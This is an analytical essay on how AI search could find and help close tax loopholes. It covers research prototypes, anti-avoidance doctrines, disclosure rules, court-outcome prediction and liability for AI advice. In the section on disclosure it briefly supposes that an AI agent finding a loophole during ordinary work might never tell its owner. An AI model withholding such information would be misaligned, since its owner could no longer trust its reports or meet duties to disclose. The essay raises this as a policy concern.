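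Some judges already try to find loopholes by hand. A federal appeals court ended one tax decision by checking that it had not approved "some sort of exotic tax shelter", but it spent only two paragraphs on this and covered only a few possibilities. The tax code has about 1.7 million words and the Treasury's regulations have 11.4 million, so nobody can know all of them. Drafters may also not think to check for loopholes in rules that seem harsh on taxpayers, such as the zero basis in the 1974 ruling, which would normally mean more tax when the company sold its shares.

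Checking one draft ruling takes far less computing than searching all of tax law. In the earlier example of a country with 100,000 tax texts, checking every pair cost $5 million, while checking one draft ruling against each existing text would cost $100.

A lawyer then has to review the results. Blair-Stanek and colleagues would accept many false alarms, because they think tax lawyers are good at judging whether a strategy is plausible but bad at foreseeing strategies themselves. Suppose 1 per cent of the checks raise a false alarm and a lawyer can dismiss each one in six minutes. A single draft would produce 1,000 false alarms and take 100 hours to review, which is manageable for an important bill. Searching every existing pair would produce 50 million false alarms and take 5 million hours to review.

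In 2022, as far as Blair-Stanek and colleagues knew, the AI needed for Shelter Check did not yet exist. The project was still at an early stage in 2023, according to Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters*. After o1-preview devised its common trust fund strategy, Blair-Stanek and colleagues announced that AI could now do what they had predicted. But a lawyer had selected the few provisions that o1-preview worked from, and Shelter Check would have to find the relevant ones itself.

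### STEALTH

Most earlier work on AI and tax aimed to help auditors. Tax authorities train models on returns and other records to find patterns that human auditors would miss. Blair-Stanek and colleagues call this the bottom-up approach. They include STEALTH in it, a system that MIT researchers built with the non-profit research organisation MITRE between 2012 and 2015.

Taxpayers used partnerships and similar entities to underreport more than $91 billion of income a year between 2006 and 2009, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. STEALTH targeted these entities. It simulated different sequences of transactions that achieved the same economic result but led to very different tax bills, then looked for signs in the transactions that an auditor could use to identify which taxpayers were breaking the rules.

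Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, let simulated tax schemes and audit policies evolve in response to each other. They tested the method on a known scheme called iBOB. The simulation went through cycles, and neither side won for good. The researchers hoped a tax authority could use the method to anticipate which schemes would appear after it changed its audits.

STEALTH relied on simulation, so it did more than search old tax returns. It differs from Shelter Check mainly in who uses the results. STEALTH helps an auditor decide what to look for under the existing law, while Shelter Check would help a drafter change the law before anyone could use the scheme. Shelter Check can't detect a taxpayer who lies about the facts, so audits would still be necessary.

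### Rediscovering the Double Irish

In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) used a more formal method, searching a coded version of the law. They translated about a dozen laws and legal principles into Prolog, a programming language that works out what follows from a set of written facts and rules.

Their simulation worked like this:

1. An American company owns a technology patent. It can earn $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland, provided that it has a company in each country with the right to use the patent.
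2. The program builds a corporate group one step at a time. It can open a subsidiary, license the patent from one company to another, or transfer the patent to a subsidiary. It can also use Bermuda, which has no customers but very low taxes.
3. For each group, the program applies the tax rules and calculates the profit after tax and set-up costs.
4. It explores thousands of possible groups, spending more of its time on profitable ones as the search goes on.

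Every group that trades in all four countries earns the same $1.13 billion from customers, so their after-tax profits would be nearly equal if the law treated them alike. But Fratrič and colleagues found the profits fell into distinct levels, which suggested some groups were using loopholes. Groups at the most profitable level used one Dutch tax provision an average of 2.9 times each, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 times at the other levels.

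This pointed to the Netherlands but did not reveal the whole scheme. A second program looked for a structure that the most profitable groups shared. It found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to companies elsewhere. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

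About 83 per cent of the groups flagged by the resulting rule were highly profitable, but the rule seems to have missed a third of the highly profitable groups. Fratrič and colleagues report that it caught 99 per cent of them, but their other figures fit only if they swapped two labels. They warn against banning everything such a rule flags, since that would also stop some legitimate businesses.

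The program rediscovered a famous scheme that the researchers had chosen in advance, and it searched a set of laws that included the ones the scheme needed. This is much easier than finding an unknown scheme in a whole tax code. The main obstacle was translating the law into Prolog, which was harder than the search and which even large language models did not do well enough.

### One house sale, two answers

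In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) used language models to help with the translation. They studied an American rule on selling a main home. A single owner who has owned and lived in the home for two years can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, and a married couple up to $500,000. People who have to move sooner, for example because of a job, can exclude a proportion of the limit.

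The statute applies that proportion to the individual limit or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable". It doesn't explain which one applies if only one spouse has met the two-year test. Suppose a husband has owned and lived in a house for 30 months, but his wife has lived there for only 12 when her job moves. There are two ways to calculate their limit:

- **Separately:** he gets his full $250,000, and she gets 12/24 of $250,000, which is $125,000. Together they can exclude $375,000.
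- **Jointly:** they get 12/24 of $500,000, which is $250,000.

If they gained $400,000, they would owe tax on $25,000 under the first reading and $150,000 under the second. An IRS regulation has since settled the question in favour of the first reading.

Yadamsuren and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to find the inconsistency without any code. It succeeded with one of three prompts, the one that quoted "whichever is applicable". They then had it translate the section into Prolog. The early code had four serious errors. One was that it included only one of the two readings, so it could not have found the conflict. They corrected the errors with help from GPT-5, which compared the code with an earlier formal version by the law professor Sarah Lawsky.

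The corrected program gave the same answers every time and found further conflicts by itself. For example, if one spouse had used the exclusion on another home 23 months earlier, the couple's limit was $489,583 on one reading and $479,167 on the other. Both readings gave the same limit at 24 months.

The program could find every family for whom the two readings gave different answers, but only after a person, in this case Lawsky, had noticed that there were two readings. The method is therefore more useful for checking a suspected problem than for finding a new one, though a drafter choosing between two wordings might want that kind of check.

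Even simple tests could catch some errors. *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* (Lawsky, 2024) describes a tax credit that Congress created in 2017. In some circumstances, people could claim it only if they earned less than an "exemption amount" defined elsewhere in the tax code. The same act set that amount at $0, so nobody in those circumstances could qualify. If Congress had written the bill as a computer program and tested it on a few imaginary taxpayers, it would have found the mistake before the vote. Instead, the IRS had to fix it afterwards.

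Lawsky doesn't propose turning all law into code. Where Congress has deliberately left a word such as "gift" open, the program can ask the user to supply the amount. She warns that a formal version of tax law would make loopholes easier for taxpayers to find, and that the worst outcome would be if private firms had such a version and the government didn't.

### Defenders and searchers

Rule-makers can search a draft for loopholes before anyone can exploit them. This advantage is greatest for a tax authority or court that writes its rules in private. A bill is often public before the vote, so advisers can search it too, though they can't profit from a loophole until the bill becomes law. Rule-makers don't have this head start with laws already in force.

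Rule-makers would like to find every loophole in a draft, because an adviser needs only one good one. Suppose a draft contains 20 loopholes and a scan has a 90 per cent chance of finding each. The chance of finding all 20 is only about 12 per cent, but on average only two would remain, so the scan would still be well worth running. Advisers using the same model might well miss those two as well. The greater danger is that advisers have a better model or private information that the rule-makers lack.

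Rule-makers also spend less on verification. KPMG had to pay for opinions on whether its Isle of Man scheme would survive a challenge, but a drafter who is unsure whether a gap would survive in court can add a sentence to close it. That sentence might catch ordinary transactions or leave the underlying gap open, as many of the patches in SocioHack did.

Outside researchers can help because they can read the statutes, even though they can't see tax returns. Ringe and Folkerts looked for flaws in German law, much as white-hat hackers look for flaws in software to get them fixed. In a passage that Schneier quotes, they say lawmakers may need advanced AI to make legislation harder to exploit. But a researcher who publishes a serious loophole also shows everyone else how to use it, which is risky if the government takes years to respond.

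Private firms have a stronger incentive than rule-makers to search for loopholes, because they can sell them to clients. An official who prevents a loophole can't point to any revenue from doing so, because nobody ever uses it. Van Durme said in Fox Business that if his small team was making progress, "a much larger, better funded corporate effort could be making it faster". A government could afford the same computing power, but it would first have to decide that it was worth paying to prevent losses it would never see.

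### Patching tax law and patching software

Finding a loophole early is less useful if the government can't close it. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, Schneier compares tax law with software. Software companies can run automatic bug-finding tools before they release a program, pay outsiders who report flaws afterwards, and quickly send every user a corrected version. Changing a tax statute, however, takes a vote, and in the United States tax votes are often bitter.

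One of his examples is a mistake in the 2017 tax act that gave some families of dead soldiers surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but Congress had not corrected it when he wrote. If lawmakers are slow to fix an error that nobody defends, they will probably be slower to close a loophole whose users lobby to keep it.

Tax authorities can sometimes act faster. The 2017 act also capped the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, so some homeowners tried to pay their 2018 taxes in 2017 to avoid the cap. The IRS ruled before the end of the year that this usually wouldn't work. Schneier points out that a loophole can also survive because nobody blocks or approves it, and eventually become a normal way of doing business.

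This makes checking before enactment more valuable in law than in software. Changing a sentence might take an afternoon while a law is still a draft, but years once it is enacted. Better search of existing laws could turn up more loopholes than the legislature has time to fix.

### Loopholes that lawmakers want

Shelter Check would help most with loopholes that lawmakers didn't intend. But lobbyists often ask for special provisions. Schneier cites a tax break for oil and gas investment partnerships in the 2017 tax act, and describes this as hacking the process that makes tax law. Whether such a provision counts as a loophole depends on whether its purpose is defined by what its sponsor wanted or by what the act was supposed to achieve for the public.

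Legislators could use an AI scan to see what a provision would do before they voted on it. A sponsor who wanted to hide a benefit in the provision could use the same scan to check that the benefit worked and was hard to notice. The effect of scanning would therefore depend partly on whether the public could see the results.

### Leo Katz's objection

The legal scholar Leo Katz thinks that better drafting can't solve the problem because loopholes don't come from bad drafting in the first place. In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, he attacks what he calls the mismatch theory, which holds that loopholes exist because lawmakers find it hard to write words that exactly match their purpose. He offers three counterexamples:

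- Devout people find ways round religious commandments. Some Jews have a non-Jew turn on the lights for them on the Sabbath, for example, but they don't believe that God made a drafting mistake.
- People under dictatorships use loopholes even though their rulers aren't bound by law. In the early 1980s, Poles protested by walking through town with their hats on backwards during the official news broadcast, and the government didn't know how to stop them.
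- Many people feel better about misleading someone than about telling an outright lie, even when no written rule is involved.

Katz's book *Why the Law Is So Perverse* explains loopholes differently, using the theory of voting. When a law weighs several aims, people can sometimes change the outcome by changing the options, much as a politician can win a vote by adding an alternative. On this view, some loopholes would remain even if the drafters made no mistakes.

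His examples show that people look for ways round rules for reasons other than bad drafting, but not that bad drafting never creates loopholes. The orphan subsidiary worked because a statute counted directorships instead of votes, and Parliament later changed the test. The religious example also has another explanation, since a believer may think God chose the words carefully and meant to allow whatever they permit. Few people would say that about a tax act. In Poland, the government could have banned backward hats but would have looked ridiculous, so the obstacle was partly the embarrassment of enforcing a ban.

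Katz is more persuasive about rules that have no good amendment. He describes a visitor to the United States from a brutal dictatorship who has never spoken against it. A lawyer suggests that he criticise the regime now, so that he will face persecution at home and qualify for asylum. An AI system could easily find this strategy. But if Congress refused asylum to everyone who first spoke out abroad, it would also send genuine dissidents back to danger. In such cases, lawmakers who learn of a gap from a scan must still choose between leaving it open and harming people the rule is meant to protect.

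### Government use in 2026

As of December 2026, no legislature, tax authority or regulator appears to have publicly reported using a tool like Shelter Check to test its own rules. Some may do so privately, since a tax authority would have good reason not to tell advisers which gaps it had found. The public evidence for these tools therefore comes from research prototypes.

Germany has done some of the preparatory work. TUM Legal Tech's *Digital-Ready Tax Law* describes a study of how to write tax law that both people and computers can process. The Federal Ministry of Finance funded the study, which researchers at the Technical University of Munich began in mid-2024. In *KI-gestützte Gesetzgebung* (Schultz, Pospisil and colleagues, 2025), the researchers report that officials still write most statutory text by hand.

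The German government's more immediate plans concern tax administration. Its draft tax act for 2026 would let tax offices train AI on real taxpayers' data, according to heise online's *Tax Office 2.0*. That could help them process returns and perhaps spot unusual ones, but it wouldn't test whether a new law contains a loophole.

*AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that US congressional staff have started using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and that the lawyers who review the bills say fixing them takes longer than drafting them. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) describes the House's legislative drafting office as swamped with bills full of errors.

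AI may also make laws longer. *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, an essay on Schneier's website, predicts that American legislators will use it to keep up with increasingly complicated legislation. Longer laws have more provisions that can interact. An act with 100 provisions has 4,950 possible pairs, while one with 200 has 19,900. A scanner could check every pair, but the same kind of lawyers who already struggle to correct AI-written bills would have to review what it flagged.

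## Do anti-avoidance principles, disclosure rules and adviser duties still work when search is cheap?

Governments don't have to find every loophole before someone uses it. Judges can use a broad principle to reject an arrangement that the detailed rules seem to allow. Promoters and taxpayers must report certain schemes, so the authorities hear about them early. Advisers who sell bad schemes risk large penalties and the loss of their licences and reputations. Governments and courts developed these defences when a new scheme took skilled people months to design, and cheap search affects each defence differently.

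### Ramsay and general anti-avoidance rules

The best-known British anti-avoidance principle comes from the House of Lords' 1981 decision in Ramsay. As McBarnet describes, the scheme used two loans at 11 per cent interest, then raised the rate on one to 22 per cent and cut the other to zero, so one loan became worth more and the other less. The taxpayer claimed that the gain was exempt from tax but the matching loss was deductible. The judges looked at all the steps together and found that the taxpayer had neither gained nor lost. British courts have since used this approach to work out what a tax provision is for and whether a transaction, viewed realistically, falls within it.

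A general anti-avoidance rule puts a similar power into a statute. Britain's rule, enacted in 2013, covers arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. HMRC has to ask an independent panel for an opinion before using it. The closest American equivalent, the economic substance doctrine, denies a tax benefit if the transaction does not meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position. It began in the courts in the 1930s, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010, according to Tax Notes. The statute also requires the transaction to have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

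Anti-avoidance principles can cover schemes that nobody has seen before. When Britain changed its payroll tax rules to cover bonuses paid in gold, and then in wine, employers switched to something else each time, but a judge applying a principle can reject a scheme that pays bonuses in any commodity. That makes principles more useful when AI produces many different schemes. But someone still has to apply the principle to each one, which takes time and money.

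### The economics of rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to write than standards, because lawmakers have to decide in advance what a rule will allow. Standards are usually harder to use, because people have to work out what the law requires before they act and a judge has to do so afterwards.

In a simple version of this argument, let $C$ be the cost of writing the law and $a$ the average cost of working out what it requires in one case. Over $n$ cases, the rule is cheaper if

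$$n > \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{standard}}}{a_{\text{standard}} - a_{\text{rule}}}$$

Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $50 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $500 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall if more than 2,000 cases arise. If AI cuts the standard's $500 cost per case to $100, that threshold rises to 18,000. Cheaper legal analysis can therefore favour standards, although AI may also make rules cheaper to write.

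This calculation leaves out creative compliance. A rule that is easy to apply is also easy to search for gaps, which is a reason to use a standard even where a rule would otherwise cost less. But if AI helps thousands of people invent different arrangements, the courts may have to apply the standard thousands of times.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard whose meaning a court settles later, if they can cheaply find out how the rule applies to them. AI could make standards better guides for people who want to comply, but it could also show others how far they can go without breaching them.

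### How principles turn into rules

Principles also tend to narrow over time, as the British accounting standard on reporting substance did once some companies treated its examples as rules. In Australia, an official review asked for a statement of when the general anti-avoidance rule would not apply, but wanted this clarity "without mapping the minefield". McBarnet says this only restates the problem. Every ruling on a particular case also gives advisers new material, and they may treat the authority's failure to challenge a practice as approval.

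AI will probably speed up the redesign of avoidance schemes after a court ruling. Advisers studied the Ramsay judgment by hand to redesign theirs, but a language model could search thousands of judgments and guidance notes for the facts that judges mentioned when they rejected a scheme.

Even a deliberately vague definition can have gaps. After Parliament replaced the definition that had allowed the orphan subsidiary, a company had to include another business in its group accounts if it held a "participating interest" in that business and actually exercised control over it. Legislators refused to define these terms further because they didn't want to show companies how to avoid the rule again.

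Companies responded with the deadlocked joint venture. Two companies each took half of a business and claimed that neither actually controlled it, so both left its debts out of their accounts. This was less convenient than an orphan subsidiary, in which the parent's directors could outvote the bank's, because in a true deadlock each company needed a partner with real power to block its decisions. The catch-all definition didn't end the practice, but it made the arrangement harder to set up. Companies would still need such a partner even if searching for loopholes were free.

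Some companies also got round the requirement that accounts give a "true and fair view" by putting the true and fair version in the notes and leaving the misleading numbers in the main accounts. McBarnet explains that these numbers matter more than the notes because analysts use them to value shares and banks use them to limit a company's borrowing.

### Why authorities hesitate

British accounting regulators had the power to override literal compliance with the rules if the accounts were not true and fair, but by 2001 they had never used it against creative compliance. Instead, they had questioned companies that departed from the rules to give a truer picture. In tax, the Inland Revenue told inspectors to get permission from head office before relying on Ramsay.

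McBarnet found several reasons for this caution. A bad decision could weaken the principle in every later case. As one regulator put it, "a daft judge can kill a standard". A company that won might seek compensation for damage to its reputation. Critics also said that broad powers were uncertain, punished people retrospectively and gave officials too much discretion. Some regulators themselves thought the powers were too strong.

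None of this hesitation comes from the cost of finding loopholes, so cheap search won't remove it. But if an authority uses its strongest power only a few times a year, a larger share of schemes will go unchallenged as their number grows.

### Uncertainty as a deterrent

A rarely used power can still deter people who don't know when the authority will use it. David Tweedie, who chaired Britain's Accounting Standards Board, compared its new principles to "a cross-eyed javelin thrower" who keeps the crowd nervous. The deterrence lasts only for a while, because people eventually notice that a power is never used.

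Better prediction could weaken the deterrent sooner. Suppose a plan saves $100,000 if it succeeds. If it fails, the taxpayer repays the tax and loses another $120,000 in penalties and legal costs. With an even chance of success, the plan loses $10,000 on average, so a sensible taxpayer won't try it. Now suppose an AI system correctly identifies 80 per cent of the plans that would succeed and 80 per cent of those that would fail. If half of all plans would succeed, four in five of the plans it approves will work, and each approved plan will gain $56,000 on average.

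Systems that make such predictions already exist. Benjamin Alarie of the University of Toronto and his colleagues trained one on past tax cases to predict, with a confidence level, how courts would rule on questions such as economic substance. The work grew into a company, Blue J, which in 2021 gave the IRS a 32 per cent chance of winning an economic substance challenge against the drug company Perrigo, according to TaxProf Blog. That leaves the taxpayer a 68 per cent chance of success, which would be enough to make the plan in the example above worthwhile.

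These confidence levels can depend heavily on assumptions. Blue J's system also examined a dispute over whether a court should treat several linked transactions as one under the US step transaction doctrine. Tax Notes reports that the system gave the taxpayer a 94 per cent chance of winning if the appeal court considered a longer period of events, but the article didn't estimate how likely the court was to do so. If that chance were 50 per cent and the taxpayer were certain to lose otherwise, the overall chance of winning would be 47 per cent.

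A system trained on past decisions may also miss a change in the judges' approach. Such a system would probably have approved Mr Moodie's annuity plan in 1980, because the House of Lords had upheld a nearly identical one the year before.

Even an imperfect prediction system would help someone designing a scheme, because they could keep changing the plan until the prediction improved. Joel Barnett feared that promoters would use advance rulings from the Revenue in this way, but a private system doesn't alert the Revenue. According to McBarnet, British tax officials disliked informal questions about "hypothetical" transactions but valued them for the information they gave about new schemes. Officials could lose some of that information if advisers ask an AI system instead.

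Authorities can use prediction too. If inspectors hesitate because they might lose, a reliable forecast would help them choose strong cases and settle weak ones. But they would gain less than taxpayers if they mainly learn from it that well-designed schemes will succeed.

### Can AI reason about purpose?

In Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026), the tax practitioner Pramod Kumar Siva argues that AI's literal approach is incompatible with these principles. He says a model can arrange a transaction that meets every condition in the statute, but the result is a "technically perfect sham" because the model has no conception of business purpose or economic substance.

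Experiments suggest that this is overstated. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tested how 13 language models apply rules when the wording and the purpose conflict. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant so that noisy pets don't disturb customers. A guest with a quiet service dog breaks the wording but not the purpose, while a guest with a squawking parrot disturbs customers without breaking the wording.

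The models' judgments depended on both wording and purpose, as people's did. To check whether the models were only repeating published examples, Nunes and colleagues wrote new versions of the stories after the training cutoffs of four of the models. Wording had slightly less effect on the judgments of both the 115 human participants and all four models in the new stories than in the originals.

These stories are much easier than tax law because they state the purpose of each rule. A tax adviser may have to infer a rule's purpose from hundreds of pages, and that purpose may be disputed. Models did less well in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which found that their answers about the ordinary meaning of legal texts were not robust and matched human judgements only moderately at best.

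Tests on the tax schemes that Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected give Siva's argument some support. Most of the 36 known schemes came from the IRS's list of abusive transactions, yet without a lawyer's analysis to guide them, o3 judged 26 correct, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 22 correct and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 31 correct. But the prompt instructed the models to decide from the legal texts it supplied. They may have ignored broader principles because the prompt didn't include them, so the results don't show that the models couldn't apply them.

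A model may also apply precedent too faithfully. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had previously given to 31 American federal judges. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. A similar model might underestimate how much judges' dislike of tax avoidance affects their decisions.

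Even if Siva is right, his argument should only partly reassure tax authorities, because a technically perfect sham fails only if someone challenges it. A model that can analyse purpose could also help a promoter write a more convincing business reason for a scheme. But the model can't make that reason true, and a taxpayer who lies about it has moved from avoidance to evasion.

### Compulsory disclosure

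Since 2004, Britain has required promoters to tell HMRC about tax schemes with specified warning signs, such as an unusually high fee or an attempt to keep the scheme secret. They must do this shortly after offering the scheme to clients. HMRC can give the scheme a reference number, which clients then put on their tax returns. Disclosure lets HMRC see how the scheme works and who is using it, but doesn't make the scheme unlawful.

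At first, promoters disclosed almost 300 schemes a year, which gave HMRC far more information than it could have got from individual tax returns. Stopping the schemes was harder, as the loan schemes showed.

The American system puts duties on taxpayers as well as advisers. *Replacing Carrots with Sticks* (2022) explains that people who take part in a "reportable transaction" have to file a special form. Some categories of reportable transaction cover a particular scheme, while others depend on how an adviser sold it. For example, Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that a transaction can be reportable because the adviser asked the client to keep it confidential or promised to refund part of the fee if it failed.

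Adding a new scheme to the list can be slow. In 2022, American courts ruled that the IRS had to consult the public first, so the proposed rules in the Federal Register (2024) invited comments and provided for a hearing before certain transactions joined the list. Final rules may also be challenged or withdrawn. Late in 2025, according to Tax Controversy 360, a court allowed a tax consulting firm to challenge reporting rules for small insurance companies that businesses set up to insure themselves. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Releases Proposed Rules, ‘Dirty Dozen’ Scams List* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the IRS proposed to scrap reporting rules for certain partnership transactions it had introduced 14 months earlier. Businesses had complained that the rules were burdensome.

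Both systems depend on somebody knowing they have a scheme to report. A promoter selling a plan to 200 clients knows, but a shopkeeper who follows a chatbot's suggestion may not, and an AI agent that finds a loophole during ordinary work may never mention it to its owner. If thousands of people find slightly different schemes, the authorities also can no longer learn about all of them from one promoter.

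### Making AI-found strategies reportable

Blair-Stanek and colleagues had warned that large firms might quietly use strategies found with AI, and in 2022 they proposed a new category for such strategies to prevent this. The category would exclude strategies found with publicly available tools, because products such as legal databases and spreadsheets already included AI.

TaxProf Blog's *IRS Issues Proposed Regs Requiring Disclosure of Patented Transactions* describes an older proposal for a category based on how a strategy arose, which would make patented tax strategies reportable. A patent leaves a public record, but an adviser who used a private AI system could hide its role by saying that a colleague had the idea, or by asking a public model the right question afterwards and claiming that it had supplied the answer.

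The exemption for public tools now looks too broad. The common trust fund strategy came from o1-preview, a model that OpenAI offered to the public, so the strategy would have been exempt. But without the exemption, almost any plan might become reportable, because so many tax professionals use AI.

A better test might consider both a plan's result and how someone found it. For example, a taxpayer could have to report an AI-assisted plan only if it produced a deduction much larger than any real economic loss. That would catch the common trust fund strategy, which creates a tax loss from a straddle that lost nothing, but it would also give designers a new definition to work around.

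Disclosure has another limit, because in the United States it can protect a taxpayer from penalties if the plan is viable but wrong. Language models make plausible legal arguments cheap to produce, so more people could use disclosure this way.

Investigating and contesting the disclosed schemes would be a bigger problem than reading the disclosures. If 50,000 people each filed one disclosure and an official spent ten minutes reading each, five full-time staff could read them all in a year. But if investigating and contesting each scheme took 40 hours, the authority would need nearly 1,200 staff. AI could reduce the workload by grouping similar schemes.

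### Advisers as a brake

A human adviser can refuse to help with a scheme. An accountant, for example, might worry about losing clients, a professional licence or a court case. Someone who can't find a willing adviser may give up.

Adviser duties have never worked very well as a restraint on creative compliance at the top of the market. Loughrey argues that English regulation holds lawyers at large firms to account for how well they serve their clients, which the clients already do, but not for creative compliance. Loughrey points out that the traditional view, that lawyers shouldn't have to answer for what they do on a client's instructions, comes mainly from criminal defence, where unpopular defendants need representation. It is a weaker excuse for a lawyer who helps a bank get round capital requirements.

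Cheap AI search therefore changes less for clients whose elite advisers are willing to help them find loopholes than for people whose accountants would have refused. Those people can now ask a model instead, at least about simple plans that don't need a signed opinion.

### Who is responsible for an AI system's advice?

So far, courts have held the person who used the AI responsible. In *Thomas v. Commissioner*, the US Tax Court struck out a document that relied on invented cases. Minnesota's tax court referred a lawyer to the disciplinary authorities over an AI-written brief. Bloomberg Government cites both, along with a 2025 English High Court decision, as evidence that professionals can't delegate their duty to check what they file. It also describes a case where a taxpayer's lawyer relied on a tax exemption that AI had invented, and the taxpayer received a penalty.

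These cases concern false citations, which are easy to identify once someone checks. They don't settle what happens when a model finds a real loophole and cites the law correctly. A lawyer who checks every source may have met the duty to verify while helping a client defeat the purpose of the law.

American law puts some pressure directly on the taxpayer. According to Tax Controversy 360, the Tax Court upheld a 40 per cent penalty in late 2025 for a transaction without economic substance. The penalty is strict-liability, so relying on an opinion from a professional or a chatbot is no defence. It falls to 20 per cent if the taxpayer properly disclosed the transaction. The court also held that judges must decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant to a transaction before applying it, which gives taxpayers another point to argue.

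The position of AI companies is much less clear. British disclosure law defines a promoter partly as someone whose business provides tax services, which may or may not cover a company selling a general-purpose chatbot. In the United States, an adviser generally has to report a transaction only after earning at least a set amount from the advice, such as $50,000 for many schemes aimed at individuals. A monthly chatbot subscription costs far less than that. Penalties for promoting abusive schemes may be easier to apply to a company that markets AI specifically for tax avoidance.

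Professional rules mostly leave responsibility with humans. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* says British tax bodies have issued guidance calling on professionals to keep using their judgement. It urges American regulators to state that AI should assist licensed professionals, not replace them. Such a rule would help professionals' clients but do little about people who never hire a professional.

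Governments could instead require AI companies to stop their models from helping with abusive schemes. A few companies supply the leading models, so one change could affect millions of users. But abusive requests are hard to recognise because a user can get a loophole without asking for one, as in the SocioHack experiments. A strict filter would also block honest questions about tax, and users could switch to a model they can run themselves.

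### How many schemes can authorities challenge?

Anti-avoidance principles, disclosure rules and adviser duties all eventually depend on someone challenging a bad scheme. Suppose a scheme saves $100,000 in tax and the authority wins 90 per cent of its challenges. A taxpayer who loses repays the tax plus a 40 per cent penalty, for a total of $140,000. Taxpayers who use the scheme gain on average unless the authority challenges at least 79 per cent of them. If it can challenge only 10 per cent, the penalty would have to be about ten times the tax saved to remove that gain.

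This leaves out legal fees and damage to reputation, which deter many taxpayers. But it shows why a high success rate in court may not be enough, because an authority with a fixed number of lawyers could keep winning almost every case while challenging a shrinking share of schemes.

Staff shortages make this harder. Tax Notes Federal (2025) reported that the IRS was losing staff and did not expect to audit more tax-exempt organisations. AI-written filings with invented citations also create extra work for courts, as University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* notes.

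Test cases help less when people use different versions of a scheme, because each person can argue the decision doesn't apply to theirs. AI can write that argument cheaply. The authority can also use AI to compare versions and draft replies, but a judge may still have to hear the dispute.

People who expect the law to keep up point out that governments set the rules for these disputes. Since 2014, HMRC has been able to demand the disputed tax from users of many disclosed schemes before a dispute is settled, so a taxpayer gains nothing by dragging out the case. Governments could also create specialist tribunals, or require approval before anyone uses certain types of arrangement. Requiring approval would mean the authority didn't have to discover these arrangements itself, but it would also delay legitimate businesses.

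Others think private actors will move faster. A company can adopt a new AI system in days, while a court has to hear both sides and a legislature has to vote. Michael Schler (2025), an American tax lawyer, calls the process for making US tax law "clearly very flawed" because Congress relies on special budget procedures to pass it. He argues that the large tax act of 2025 created more cases in which people in similar economic positions pay different amounts of tax. Each difference gives people a reason to rearrange their affairs to pay less tax.

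Courts can't respond just by deciding cases faster. If officials rejected thousands of arrangements with little explanation, the complaints McBarnet recorded about uncertainty and arbitrary power would become stronger. AI could help a tribunal sort claims and find relevant decisions, but a taxpayer who followed the wording of the law would still expect a person to explain why that wasn't enough.
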